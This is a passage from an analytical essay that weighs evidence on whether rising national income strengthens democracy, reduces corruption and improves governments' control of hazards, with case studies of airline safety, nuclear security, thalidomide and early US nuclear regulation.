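Several economists and political scientists replied that the 2008 study used too short a period. According to Treisman, Boix found in 2011 that income predicts democratization and democratic survival when the data include every year since the mid-nineteenth century. Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg found a similar pattern for primary education, and estimated that its spread produced half of the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000. In the postwar data of Acemoglu and colleagues, an extra year of schooling had no detectable effect on democracy.

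Acemoglu and colleagues had themselves tested a longer period, using observations every 25 years from 1875 to 2000. They estimated the effect of income at −0.020, with a standard error of 0.093. But they required complete data for every date, which left only 25 countries. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that fixed-effects regressions overestimate income's effect on democracy when the sample includes a critical juncture, because the juncture changes both at once. A longer record may include one, since they count nineteenth-century industrialization as a possible juncture. Their theory is therefore consistent with both a positive result from the nineteenth century and a null result from the twentieth, so it is hard to test with these data.

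Jess Benhabib and two colleagues raised a different problem. Democracy scores have a maximum, so a country that already has the top score can't improve it, however much richer it gets. Suppose four countries double their incomes. Two rise from 0.4 to 0.5, while the other two stay at the maximum of 1. The average gain is 0.05, but the two countries that had room to improve gained 0.1 each.

Treisman reports that the effect of development became larger and more significant when Benhabib and colleagues adjusted for the democracy index's upper limit. The adjustment makes sense for studying whether growth helps countries that aren't yet fully democratic. But we can learn little from it about countries already at the top, because the method has to infer improvements that the index can't record.

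### Whether the method could have found an effect

Erich Gundlach and Martin Paldam object to the equation itself, arguing in *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* that this approach "must produce insignificant income effects". In *A farewell to critical junctures* (2008), they explain that most political systems stay the same for long periods, so a country's last score predicts its next one very well and leaves little for income to explain.

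For example, if persistence is 0.95 and the long-run effect of income is 0.14, the effect in a single period is 0.14 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.007. A researcher could easily mistake an effect this small for zero, especially after fixed effects have removed much of the variation in income.

This is a fair warning, but "must" is too strong. With fixed effects and five-year steps, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the persistence of democracy scores at only 0.379. They also found no significant effect of income when they left out the previous democracy score. Other economists, using the same equation and data, have found significant effects in particular groups of countries.

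Gundlach and Paldam's own alternative has a serious weakness. They use nine dates between 1820 and 2003, with a fixed effect for each country, and find that each unit of log income adds 3.15 points to the Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10. That is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they don't include a separate term for each date, so they count the worldwide rise in both income and democracy over those two centuries as an effect of income.

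Treisman also cites Matteo Bobba and Decio Coviello, who found a positive effect of income on democracy using an estimator that works better for variables that change slowly. The estimator is valid only if a country's recent growth is unrelated to its permanent level of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues think this assumption is implausible, and it would be false if the same old institutions made a country both democratic and fast-growing.

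### Instruments from prehistory

*A farewell to critical junctures* also tries to estimate the long-run effect of income on democracy, using prehistoric biology and geography as instruments. Farming began earlier in places with wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate. It also spread more easily across continents that run east to west, because places at the same latitude tend to have similar climates. Gundlach and Paldam argue that these conditions helped determine which countries are rich today, but could not have resulted from modern institutions.

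One study uses other variables to predict the incomes of 101 countries, then relates predicted income to democracy in 1995. Each unit of log income adds 2.75 Polity points, almost the same as the 2.83 from an ordinary regression. By this estimate, the income gap between Ghana and Thailand should have put Thailand about 4.9 points ahead, but it was 10 points ahead.

Gundlach and Paldam conclude that long-run causation runs only from income to democracy, and say this comes close to finding the "Holy Grail" of economic and political history. Their conclusion is much stronger than the evidence can support. Early farming societies also developed states, armies and organized religions, any of which could have affected politics without first making a country richer. If so, the instruments are affected by some of the same historical influences that distort the ordinary regression, so it isn't surprising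 that the two estimates agree.

The instruments pass a standard statistical test, but it only checks whether they give similar estimates, so it can miss a flaw they share. Gundlach and Paldam also report in a footnote that when they run the analysis in reverse, democracy explains income about as well as it does in the ordinary regression. They dismiss this result because the instruments predict democracy too weakly, but it is still a reason to doubt that instruments based on prehistoric plants and animals can show which way causation runs.

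### One year and twenty years

Treisman's reply is more convincing because he keeps both country and year fixed effects. He uses data since 1820 and looks at how often autocracies have become democratic after 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the estimated chance is at an income of $10,000 a head than at $1,000.

| Period | At least minimally competitive elections | Competitive elections in which all men can vote | Liberal democracy |
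|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 years | 37 | 25 | 13 |
| 20 years | 69 | 55 | 23 |

The yearly differences are too small to be statistically significant. Over twenty years, the effect on elections is large and significant. The effect on liberal democracy, which also requires things like independent courts and civil liberties, is much smaller and falls just short of significance.

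If a country's income doubles rather than rising tenfold, the same estimates imply that its twenty-year chance of competitive elections rises by about 21 percentage points and its chance of liberal democracy by about 7. The difference matters for controlling hazards because a country can hold competitive elections without courts or journalists free to investigate the government.

Treisman attributes the delay to the need for a trigger, but a small yearly effect could also explain it by accumulating. An extra 1.5 points a year would add up to roughly 30 points over twenty years, and the yearly estimate is so imprecise that the total could be all 69. His results are good evidence that the one-year studies missed something, but they don't show that a trigger is necessary.

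Acemoglu and colleagues had also tried observations twenty years apart, and estimated an effect of −0.030. But they had only 192 observations from 118 countries, fewer than two per country, and the standard error was 0.156. The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.28, higher than the 0.233 they estimated without fixed effects, so their twenty-year result doesn't really contradict Treisman's.

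World events also matter a great deal. By Treisman's count, almost three quarters of the net increase in the number of democracies since 1820 came in 1917–21, 1944–50, 1988–95 and 1999–2007. A dictatorship that reached middle income in 1985 was much more likely to become democratic soon afterwards than one that reached it in 1930.

### Where the effect may differ

An average effect of zero could hide a positive effect in some countries and a negative one in others. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012), Cervellati, Jung and colleagues tested this with the 2008 study's data by letting the effect of income differ between former colonies and countries that were never colonized.

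The estimated effect of income on democracy was positive in countries that had never been colonies, ranging from 0.08 to 0.21 in the five-year data, and negative in former colonies, ranging from −0.06 to −0.14. In the never-colonized countries, log income rose by an average of 1.22 between 1960 and 2000, meaning that income more than tripled. By these estimates, that growth would have raised their democracy scores by 0.10 to 0.26, not counting any further gains through persistence.

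The negative effect was about twice as large in former colonies that had no constraints on the executive in 1900, and close to zero in those that had some. One possible explanation is that growth helps rulers who face few constraints, while a recession makes people more willing to revolt because they have less to lose. On this view, growth can delay democracy in some countries even if it encourages it in others.

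The evidence for the negative result is stronger. Cervellati and colleagues also found it when they used trading partners' income as an instrument, but that instrument was too weak to be reliable for countries that had never been colonies. Many of those countries are in Europe, which had its own waves of democratization, including the end of the southern European dictatorships in the 1970s. A term for each period removes worldwide changes but not European ones. The results held when Cervellati and colleagues left out the former socialist countries, so the fall of communism alone can't explain them.

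Their classification also puts the United States, Canada and Australia among the former colonies, where income is supposed to have a negative effect on democracy. The overall pattern holds if these countries are moved to the other group, but grouping them with the other former colonies shows that colonial status is only a rough stand-in for the kind of institutions a country inherited.

Others have looked for differences between rich and poor countries, with contradictory results. In *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*, Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025) assume that people divide their time between work and political activism. In their model, when wages rise in a poor country, people work more because they badly need the money. In a rich country, they can afford to give up some pay and use the time to demand more rights.

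Using data on 151 countries from 1960 to 2010, Debowicz and colleagues estimate that each additional $1,000 of income per head lowers the democracy score by 0.83 points out of 100 in countries below $40,000 and raises it by 0.10 points in countries above. This appears to support their theory, but the result depends on where they put the dividing line. At $35,000 neither effect is statistically significant. At $50,000 or $70,000 both are, and at $100,000 the positive effect disappears again. When they fit a smooth curve instead, the turning point is around $150,000, which they consider far too high.

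The sizes of these estimates are also hard to believe. If a country grew from $10,000 to $40,000 a head, the first estimate implies a loss of 25 points. Regaining them at 0.10 points per $1,000 would take more than $250,000 of additional income per head. Even if the estimates are right, the "eventual" rise of democracy would require an income that no large country is likely to reach soon.

*Income and Democracy: Revisiting the Evidence*, an earlier paper, reports the opposite pattern, with a positive effect in poor countries that vanishes in rich ones. This result could arise because most rich democracies already score near the maximum and have little room to improve. The two papers can't both be right about poor countries, and it would be unwise to use either to predict how rising income will affect democracy in a particular poor country.

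In *Income, Democracy, and Growth*, Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2025) offer a possible explanation for some of the conflicting results. They argue that the change from a stagnant economy to sustained growth makes democracy more likely, whatever the level of income. They reason that once people build up skills and capital faster, the elite and everyone else have less to fight over, so the elite resists democracy less. When they revisited several influential studies and accounted for when each country began to grow, they found evidence consistent with this.

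Cervellati and colleagues' argument is compatible with Treisman's view that fast growth helps dictators survive. Escaping centuries of stagnation can help a country democratize even if a boom in any particular decade makes its ruler more popular. If Cervellati and colleagues are right, a country that has been growing for generations is unlikely to become much more democratic by getting richer still.

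### Does wealth keep democracies alive?

For countries that are already rich and democratic, the survival of democracy matters more than the transition to it. Treisman again finds that income has a strong effect over long periods. The estimated chance that a democracy will still be one twenty years later rises from about zero at an income of $2,000 a head to near certainty at $10,000. But this estimate is based on only 123 observations, and the result is less consistent over shorter periods or with other definitions of democracy.

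Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, also dispute that income helps democracies survive. They took the democracies that existed at five-year intervals from 1955 to 1990 and checked which had a coup within the next five years. Democracies poorer than the world average had more coups than richer ones, as Przeworski had found. But democracies poorer than their own average had no more coups than those richer than their own average. In a fuller statistical model that estimated transitions to and from democracy together, they also found no effect of income once they controlled for fixed effects.

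This shows that Przeworski's comparison could reflect some older difference between rich and poor democracies. But the second comparison, between a country's own poorer and richer years, leaves out much of the evidence that wealth protects democracy. A rich democracy that never had a coup shows no difference between those years. So even if wealth makes coups almost impossible above a certain income, this kind of test will provide very little evidence of that effect from countries above that level.

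Rich democracies have since become less democratic without coups. The American and average EU scores are both lower than in 2005. Freedom House downgraded Hungary from "Free" to "Partly Free" in 2019, when its income was far above the $10,000 at which Treisman's estimate approaches certainty.

These declines are consistent with the claim that rich democracies rarely collapse, since the United States is still rated "Free" and Hungary continued to hold multiparty elections. But they show that survival is a low standard. A government can weaken courts, harass journalists and ignore its legislature while the country still counts as a democracy in most of these studies. In Treisman's estimates for liberal democracies, which have to meet a higher standard, richer ones were slightly less likely to keep that status over 1, 5 and 10 years, although only the one-year result is statistically significant.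 The twenty-year estimate is positive, but it comes from just 57 observations.

Most of the data also end too early to cover the recent decline in democracy. The 2008 study uses data up to 2000, and Debowicz and colleagues use data up to 2010. The relationship between income and democracy may have been different when democracy was spreading around the world.

Even if income does help, its effect is small enough for other changes to outweigh it. American income per head rose by roughly a quarter between 2005 and 2025. The raw slope across countries, 0.181, is one of the higher estimates of income's effect. Based on that slope, the growth should have raised the American score by about 4 points out of 100, but the score fell by 12.

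## Does rising income make government more honest and competent?

Honest and competent officials matter more directly to controlling a hazard than elections do. A country can hold free elections and still have reactor inspectors who take bribes or don't understand the plant they are inspecting.

The harm a bribe does depends on which rule it gets around. Paldam (2019), in *The Transition of Corruption*, points out that some regulations mainly protect the profits of influential groups, and getting around one of those with a bribe may do little harm. Other regulations protect people from each other, such as compulsory vaccination against epidemics or limits on air pollution. Someone who bribes her way out of a vaccination saves herself some trouble, but other people bear much of the risk. Most rules on dangerous technologies also protect people from each other.

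Economists have studied income's effect on corruption and the rule of law less than its effect on democracy, and the data cover fewer years. Transparency International's corruption index began in 1995, with 41 countries. Three of the main studies disagree. One finds that income does nothing for the quality of government or even harms it, one finds little short-term effect on corruption or the rule of law, and one concludes that corruption vanishes as countries get rich.

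### Working backwards from governance to income

The World Bank economists Kaufmann and Kraay (2002) give the most pessimistic answer. In *Growth without Governance*, they find that better governance makes countries much richer, but that income has a weak and even negative effect on governance. Their data cover 175 countries in 2000 and 2001. They measure governance with six indices that combine expert ratings with surveys of firms and citizens. These cover accountability to citizens, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption.

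They thought no good instrument for income existed, so they inferred its effect indirectly. *Governance Redux* (Kaufmann 2003) outlines the method.

"Growth Without Governance" first estimated the effect of governance on income, using settler mortality and a country's main language as instruments. It found that improving governance by one standard deviation, roughly the difference in the rule of law between Ukraine and South Africa at the time, would raise income an estimated fourfold in the long run. It then compared this estimate with the ordinary relationship between governance and income across countries. If higher income also improved governance, the ordinary relationship would include both effects and be stronger than the instrumented estimate, but it was weaker.

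Errors in the governance scores could also make the ordinary relationship look too weak, but Kaufmann and Kraay could estimate the size of those errors from the disagreement among the sources combined in each score. In *Governance Matters III*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi put the typical error at about 0.2, on a scale where the standard deviation of governance itself is 1. Errors of that size would weaken the ordinary relationship by only about 4 percent (1 / (1 + 0.21²) = 0.96).

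A fourfold rise in income is about 1.4 units of log income. Suppose the ordinary estimate were 1.0 (an invented figure). Errors in the scores would lower 1.4 only to about 1.34, leaving a gap of 0.34. Kaufmann and Kraay explain such a gap by proposing that higher income makes governance worse.

In *Governance and Growth*, Kaufmann and Kraay (2003) suggest that state capture can keep government from improving as a country gets richer. State capture occurs when a powerful elite illicitly shapes a country's laws and policies. Such an elite benefits from bad government and can resist reform, so Kaufmann and Kraay warn against waiting for growth to improve government.

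The method is ingenious, but its negative result depends heavily on the instrumented estimate. If tropical disease lowers income in ways other than through institutions, that estimate is too high. Suppose the true effect in the example were 0.9. Errors in the scores would lower the measured effect to 0.86, below the ordinary estimate of 1.0, and the same reasoning would then imply that income improves governance. Bazzi and Clemens cite investigations, two of them by Kraay, that found many cross-country instruments to be weak, invalid or both, including some in well-known studies of governance and growth.

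The margins of error could also be too small. They reflect disagreement between sources, so they don't account for mistakes the sources share. In the example, a true error of 0.63, about three times the published one, would explain the whole gap even if income did no harm.

Oil is another possible explanation. It can make a country rich without improving its government, and a few such countries would weaken the ordinary relationship between governance and income. With this method, an effect of oil could then look like an effect of wealth in general.

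In *Techniques for dealing with reverse causality between institutions and economic performance*, Cingolani and de Crombrugghe (2012) describe Kaufmann and Kraay as dissenters from the more established view that growth and good institutions reinforce each other. Kaufmann and Kraay's study shows that the raw correlation between income and good government is weak evidence that income improves government, since it could come entirely from government's effect on income. The study is much less convincing as evidence that income makes government worse.

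### Do raters give credit for a good economy?

All of these scores depend on people's perceptions. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, argue that such measures contain a lot of error and give too much weight to businesspeople's views. They also found that countries whose economies had grown quickly in the previous two years got better scores for government effectiveness. They attribute this to a halo effect, in which raters see a booming economy and assume the government is good.

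Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, repeated this test for all six indices in seven different years. Recent growth significantly predicted a better score in 32 of the 42 cases. But when they used the logarithm of income and a measure of schooling available for more countries, the relationship was significantly positive in only 6 cases and significantly negative in 7. Even in Kurtz and Schrank's version, the halo effect accounted for only 1.6 to 5.6 percent of the differences between countries.

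This is a good defence of comparisons between countries at one time, but a halo effect could matter more when researchers follow the same country over time. As Argentina's economy collapsed between 2000 and 2002, its scores fell from 0.30 to −0.49 for government effectiveness and from 0.18 to −0.73 for the rule of law. Some of the decline was surely real, since the government defaulted on its debts and froze people's bank deposits. But it is hard to believe that the legal system got worse by almost a standard deviation in two years.

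A halo effect would make income look better for government than it is, so it can't explain why Kaufmann and Kraay found no benefit. It could, though, explain some of the positive results in other studies.

### What happens when oil prices change

Brückner and Gradstein compare each country with itself from year to year between 1984 and 2007. Their instrument is the change in the world oil price multiplied by the country's average net oil exports as a share of GDP. A 10 percent rise in the price should raise income by about 2.5 percent in a country with net oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP. Half of the countries in the sample have net exports between −0.5 and 0.2 percent of GDP, so the results depend heavily on a few big exporters.

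The table converts their main estimates into the immediate effect of doubling a country's income. Higher ratings are better.

| Rating | Scale | Effect of doubling income | Range (two standard errors either way) | Standard deviation of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of corruption | 1 to 6 | 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Law and order | 1 to 6 | 0.31 | −0.10 to 0.73 | 1.5 |
| Absence of political risk | 0 to 100 | 6.1 | 3.1 to 9.0 | 15 |

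Only the effect on political risk is statistically significant. The corruption estimate is close to zero and rules out a large immediate effect. The result for law and order is less clear because its range includes an improvement of half a standard deviation. This effect became marginally significant when Brückner and Gradstein added past savings rates as a second instrument.

Growth that is one standard deviation higher, or about 8 percentage points in a year, is estimated to improve a country's political risk rating by about 0.7 points out of 100 at first and 2.9 points in the long run. These improvements equal 0.15 and 0.65 standard deviations of the yearly changes in the rating, which are much smaller than the differences between countries.

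The long-run figure doesn't show that a permanent rise in income permanently improves government, because in the equation about 24 percent of any improvement disappears each year. If a country has one exceptional year and stays richer afterwards, its rating rises by 0.7 points, but less than 0.2 points of that remain five years later. To gain the long-run figure of 2.9 points, it would have to grow 8 percentage points faster than usual every year, indefinitely.

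The rise in the political-risk index may not reflect better institutions. The index includes the government's stability, social discontent over economic conditions, and conflict at home and abroad. An oil boom could improve all of these by raising incomes, without making officials more honest or skilled. The corruption and law-and-order components changed too little to explain much of the rise.

None of the three effects is statistically significant when Brückner and Gradstein look at changes over five years, mostly because the estimates become less precise. The estimated effects on corruption and law and order are larger than in the yearly data.

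Oil prices might also affect government other than through national income. To test this, Brückner and Gradstein used savings rates as the instrument for income and checked whether oil prices had any further effect on the ratings. They found no significant effect, but the estimate for political risk was −14.5 with a standard error of 29.6, so the test could easily have missed one. More reassuringly, the main results were similar when they left out countries with nationalized oil companies, so the improvement in political risk doesn't seem to depend on oil money going straight to the government.

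### Money in divided countries

The average effect may hide large differences between countries. Brückner and Gradstein tested whether ethnic polarization matters, using an index that reaches its maximum of 1 when a country has two groups of equal size. A country with ten equal groups is very diverse, but its polarization is only 0.36 because no two groups dominate.

In their model, people who disagree about what the government should provide agree to spend less on public services, so higher income does less to improve those services, including honest administration. They also cite theories in which rival groups fight over a windfall and waste it.

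The estimates fit this idea. In a country with a polarization of 0.2, doubling income improves the corruption rating by about 0.5 points on the six-point scale. At a polarization of 0.9, the same doubling worsens the rating by about 0.3 points. The effect turns from positive to negative at a polarization of about 0.62, and the sample average is 0.49. The results for law and order and for political risk follow the same pattern.

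The paper tested four characteristics, and only polarization made a significant difference. Ethnic diversity, average income and the previous quality of institutions did not. Testing four characteristics makes a chance finding more likely, though there was a theoretical reason to focus on polarization. The test of average income matters most for rich countries, but the instruments were too weak to show much about whether growth affects those countries differently.

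### Prehistory as an instrument for honesty

In *The transition of corruption*, Gundlach and Paldam (2008) predict modern incomes from prehistoric plants, animals and geography, as in their work on democracy. They then relate predicted income to Transparency International's corruption index, which runs from 0 for the most corrupt countries to 10 for the most honest.

With their preferred instruments and data on 98 countries, each unit of log income adds 1.52 points to the index, compared with 1.36 in an ordinary regression. The average across all versions of the estimate is about 1.4, so doubling a country's income adds about one point. The income gap between a very poor country and a very rich one predicts a difference of 4.65 points, about 60 percent of the actual difference between Haiti and Finland.

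Gundlach and Paldam conclude that long-run causation runs "entirely from income to corruption" because the instrumented estimate of income's effect on corruption is no lower than the ordinary regression estimate. If corruption kept countries poor, the ordinary regression would exaggerate that effect, and the instrumented estimate should be lower.

The objection to their work on democracy also applies here. Places that farmed early have a long history of administration, which could make officials more honest without first making the country richer.

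Income also can't explain everything in their data. By their estimates, an entirely Protestant country would score 3.2 points higher than an equally rich country with no Protestants, which is as much as a country would gain by becoming about nine times as rich. Religion may be a proxy for some older difference between countries, but such a difference could also distort the estimated effect of income.

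Their conclusion also conflicts with Kaufmann and Kraay's because the two rest on assumptions that can't both be true. Gundlach and Paldam's preferred instruments include climate and distance from the equator, so they have to assume that tropical geography affects corruption only through income. Kaufmann and Kraay have to assume that the conditions that killed European settlers, who died in the greatest numbers in the tropics, affect income only through governance. Both assumptions may well be false. Gundlach and Paldam's fails if disease led colonizers to build worse institutions, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue, and Kaufmann and Kraay's fails if a tropical climate makes countries poor directly.

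### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the length of time studied. In data on 166 countries from 1995 to 2016, Paldam finds that richer countries are much more honest, while faster-growing ones are slightly more corrupt. He estimates that this contradiction between the short and long run lasts about a dozen years. One reason he gives is that growth changes institutions, and corruption rises while they are unstable.

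Poor countries tend to be more corrupt and can grow quickly by catching up, so growth would appear to reduce honesty even if it didn't. When Paldam compares countries at the same income level, the negative relationship between growth and honesty mostly becomes insignificant. This suggests that growth has little effect on honesty either way in the short run.

He also explains why corruption might fall late and then quickly. When nearly every official takes bribes, the government can't punish them all, and honest people avoid the jobs where bribery is common. Once corruption is rare, an official with an unexplained Mercedes attracts attention. The pattern across countries fits this account. Honesty scores hardly vary with income among the poorest countries, then rise steeply from about 2.5 to about 8.5 and start to level off among the richest. Doubling a country's income may therefore improve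 honesty very little if the country is very poor or already rich.

With effects this slow, Brückner and Gradstein's results could be consistent with Gundlach and Paldam's. As a rough comparison, Gundlach and Paldam's estimate means that doubling income moves a country about 10 percent of the way along the corruption scale. In the five-year oil data, the figure is about 7 percent, with an upper limit of 22 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish a substantial benefit from none. But the stable country groups that Besley, Dann and Persson found suggest that any benefit usually takes longer than a generation.

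An oil boom raises income without necessarily bringing the social changes in Lipset's argument, so it is a better test of the simpler idea that governments improve when they can afford to hire and pay better officials than of Lipset's argument itself. The oil results give little support to that simpler idea, at least over a few years.

Kaufmann and Kraay disagree with Gundlach and Paldam mainly because they make different assumptions about geography, and more years of data on corruption will not resolve the disagreement. Neither of the differences above explains it, because both studies compare income levels across countries and draw conclusions about the long run.

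### Competence and regulation

There is less evidence about competence than about corruption. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi use an index of how professional the civil service is in 35 countries, one measure of competence that doesn't depend on general impressions of a country. Countries whose economies had grown faster over the previous twenty years had more professional civil services. They take this as a sign that competent government produces growth, but growth could also have paid for better training and salaries, and they had no instrumental variable to separate the two effects.

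The regulatory part of the governance scores may be the least suitable index for judging how well a government controls hazards, even though it sounds like the closest match. Kaufmann describes it as "lack of regulatory burden", and it draws partly on surveys of businesses. In 2003, firms in rich countries named bureaucracy, tax rates, and tax and labour regulations as their main obstacles. A company might also name a safety agency that was doing its job.

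Kaufmann and colleagues reply to the general charge of business bias by noting that firms and other raters tend to agree. In 23 African countries, for example, the correlation between firms' and ordinary citizens' ratings of government effectiveness was about 0.7. But people who agree on whether the state delivers services may still disagree about how strictly it should regulate a chemical plant. A country that weakened its safety rules as it grew richer could therefore appear in these data to have improved its regulation.

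## How rich states have regulated drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Even if growth makes governments more honest and competent, they may not control a particular hazard well. An honest official still needs the expertise to recognise a dangerous product and the power to stop it. Aviation is the best test across many countries because nearly every country has airlines and a fatal crash is hard to hide.

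### Airline deaths and national income

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has spent decades comparing airline safety around the world. The table gives his estimates of the chance of dying on a randomly chosen scheduled flight. The earlier figures come from INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), a summary of his research, and the later ones from his *Airline Safety* (2019).

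| Home country of the airline | 2000–2007 | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Long rich, such as the United States, Japan and Ireland | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 21.6 million |
| Newly rich or industrializing, such as Taiwan, Brazil and India | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 7.5 million |
| Less developed | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

The pattern by income is strong, but the middle group doesn't fit it well. Barnett originally split that group into places such as Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which had recently reached rich-world incomes or life expectancy, and nine industrializing countries, including Brazil, China and India. He merged the two because their safety records for 2000 to 2007 were almost identical (Barnett, *Moving Up*, 2013). Singapore and Hong Kong had first-world incomes, but on air safety "they haven't caught up", he said in the Taipei Times (2010).

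Barnett wondered whether culture was the reason, since a co-pilot who defers to authority may not challenge a captain's mistake. But between 2008 and 2012, passengers in the middle group were almost as safe as those in the long-rich countries (1 death in 16 million boardings, against 1 in 18 million). South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths in those years. National culture rarely changes that fast, and Barnett warned against cultural explanations after seeing the new figures.

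MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) reports that by 2018 to 2022 the top two groups of countries had the same risk of death, about 1 in 80 million boardings. The second group included Singapore and India, though Singapore's income per head was roughly 30 times India's. In the remaining countries the risk was 36.5 times as high as in the top group. But Barnett and his co-author now sort countries partly by their safety records, which guarantees a gap between the groups. One Chinese crash also caused 123 of the 153 deaths in the top two groups, so a single accident can change the results. In 2025 an Air India crash killed 241 people on board, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

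China is the most striking exception. From 2008 to 2017 its airlines had one death per 79.6 million boardings, a better record than the long-rich countries had, even though China's income was a fraction of theirs. In the 1990s Chinese airlines had been among the most dangerous in the world. In *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, Fuller credits a reform under Yang Yuanyuan, who took over the aviation regulator in 2002 with the power to shut down airlines and fire ineffective officials. He sent staff to train in the United States and Europe, let foreign investigators visit crash sites, and allowed IATA to audit Chinese airlines and publish the results.

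Boeing and Airbus also had reason to help, because they wanted to keep selling planes in China. American regulators could stop unsafe Chinese airlines from landing in the United States. So China, a poor autocracy, borrowed much of its regulatory capacity from richer countries. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that a despotic state will be slow to learn about its own failures, but here foreign pressure and expertise seem to have made up for that.

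Statistical studies of aviation safety find that income matters even after allowing for other differences. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) compared 68 countries, controlling for the number of flights, winter weather and a measure of culture. A country with $10,000 more income per head had five to seven fewer accidents between 1970 and 2012. The size of that effect is hard to take literally, because the equation subtracts the same number of accidents whether a country has a handful of flights or millions. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found that fatality rates were related to national income and to compliance with international standards.

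The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether each state has the laws, staff and procedures to oversee aviation. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) compares the audit results with two World Bank governance scores, government effectiveness and regulatory quality. It finds that states with more effective governments have better oversight. The link is less clear for regulatory quality, which partly reflects how businesses feel about regulation. This is only a comparison between countries, but it is the most direct evidence that general competence helps a state control a specific hazard.

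### Ratings of nuclear security

Thefts of nuclear material are too rare and too secret to compare in the same way, so researchers rate each country's precautions instead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, scores the 22 countries that hold material usable in nuclear weapons. In NTI's *What the data shows* (2026), the top ten countries are all rich, led by Australia with 92 points out of 100. Pakistan, Russia, India, Iran and North Korea come last. In between, Kazakhstan (72) and Belarus (70) score higher than France (69) and the United States (66), and South Africa (61) scores higher than Israel (51).

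The index somewhat exaggerates the link with good government, because NTI (2026) includes corruption and effective governance in its scores. It also counts growing stocks of dangerous material, which puts countries with large nuclear programmes at a disadvantage. But that can't explain all the variation among rich countries. Of the four with nuclear weapons, Britain scores 82 and Israel 51.

Some individual rules have even less to do with income. Fourteen countries require nuclear operators to assess their security culture, meaning whether staff take security seriously. They include Argentina, Indonesia, Jordan and Ukraine, but not the United States, France, Germany or Japan.

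Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, studied the related question of how well countries follow international rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The rule of law strongly predicted compliance on average, but Argentina and South Africa complied much better than predicted and Malaysia complied worse. Conroy concluded that the rule of law probably has less influence in individual cases than the average suggests.

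### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Some women took it for nausea in early pregnancy, and it damaged the developing limbs of their babies. By one common estimate it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

In 1960, West Germany and Britain were rich democracies, but neither required a company to show a regulator that a new drug was safe before selling it. The United States had required this since Congress passed a law in 1938, the year after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The American advantage therefore came more from an earlier disaster than from higher income.

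The law was also weak because a drug was automatically approved if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, some of them part-time, because the pay was poor for doctors. Frances Kelsey had just joined when she got the thalidomide application in September 1960. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

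Kelsey's two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, both found problems. The chemist, who could read German, spotted mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so its apparent safety in them might mean little for people. Kelsey found that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. Merrell, the American distributor, repeatedly sent more material, which the reviewers still found inadequate. Early in 1961 Kelsey also read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to painful nerve damage.

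None of these objections was about birth defects, which nobody at the FDA knew about. But if Kelsey had let the first 60 days pass, thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States about a year before the press linked it to birth defects. According to The Independent, the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the link in November 1961, and the drug was off the German market within ten days. By then, or soon afterwards, about 2,000 affected babies had been born in Britain.

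Canada gives good reason to doubt that the law made the difference. It also required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and it had already approved thalidomide when Kelsey began her review, as Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*. The drug stayed on sale there until March 1962, months after West Germany and Britain had stopped selling it. In East Germany, a poorer country and a dictatorship, an expert committee rejected the drug. So the power to refuse approval was necessary in the United States, but it protected people only because a reviewer used it.

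The United States only partly avoided the harm from thalidomide. Companies could hand out unapproved drugs for "trials" without permission, and Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors. At least 17 children affected by the drug were born there.

Congress closed these gaps in 1962. Companies now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The law also ended automatic approval and brought human trials under federal control. A bill was already pending when the news broke, and the FDA says the near disaster helped it pass.

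The countries that suffered much more were slower to act. Britain set up a voluntary review committee in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968. West Germany didn't require proof of safety and effectiveness by law until 1976. Its delay suggests that wealth and a terrible shock aren't enough to produce strict regulation quickly.

### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to run, so a strict safety decision could set back its own programme. In the early 1970s, public hearings examined emergency cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a meltdown if a reactor loses its normal coolant. The hearings revealed that some of the government's own engineers had serious doubts about these systems and that the commission had discouraged them from speaking up.

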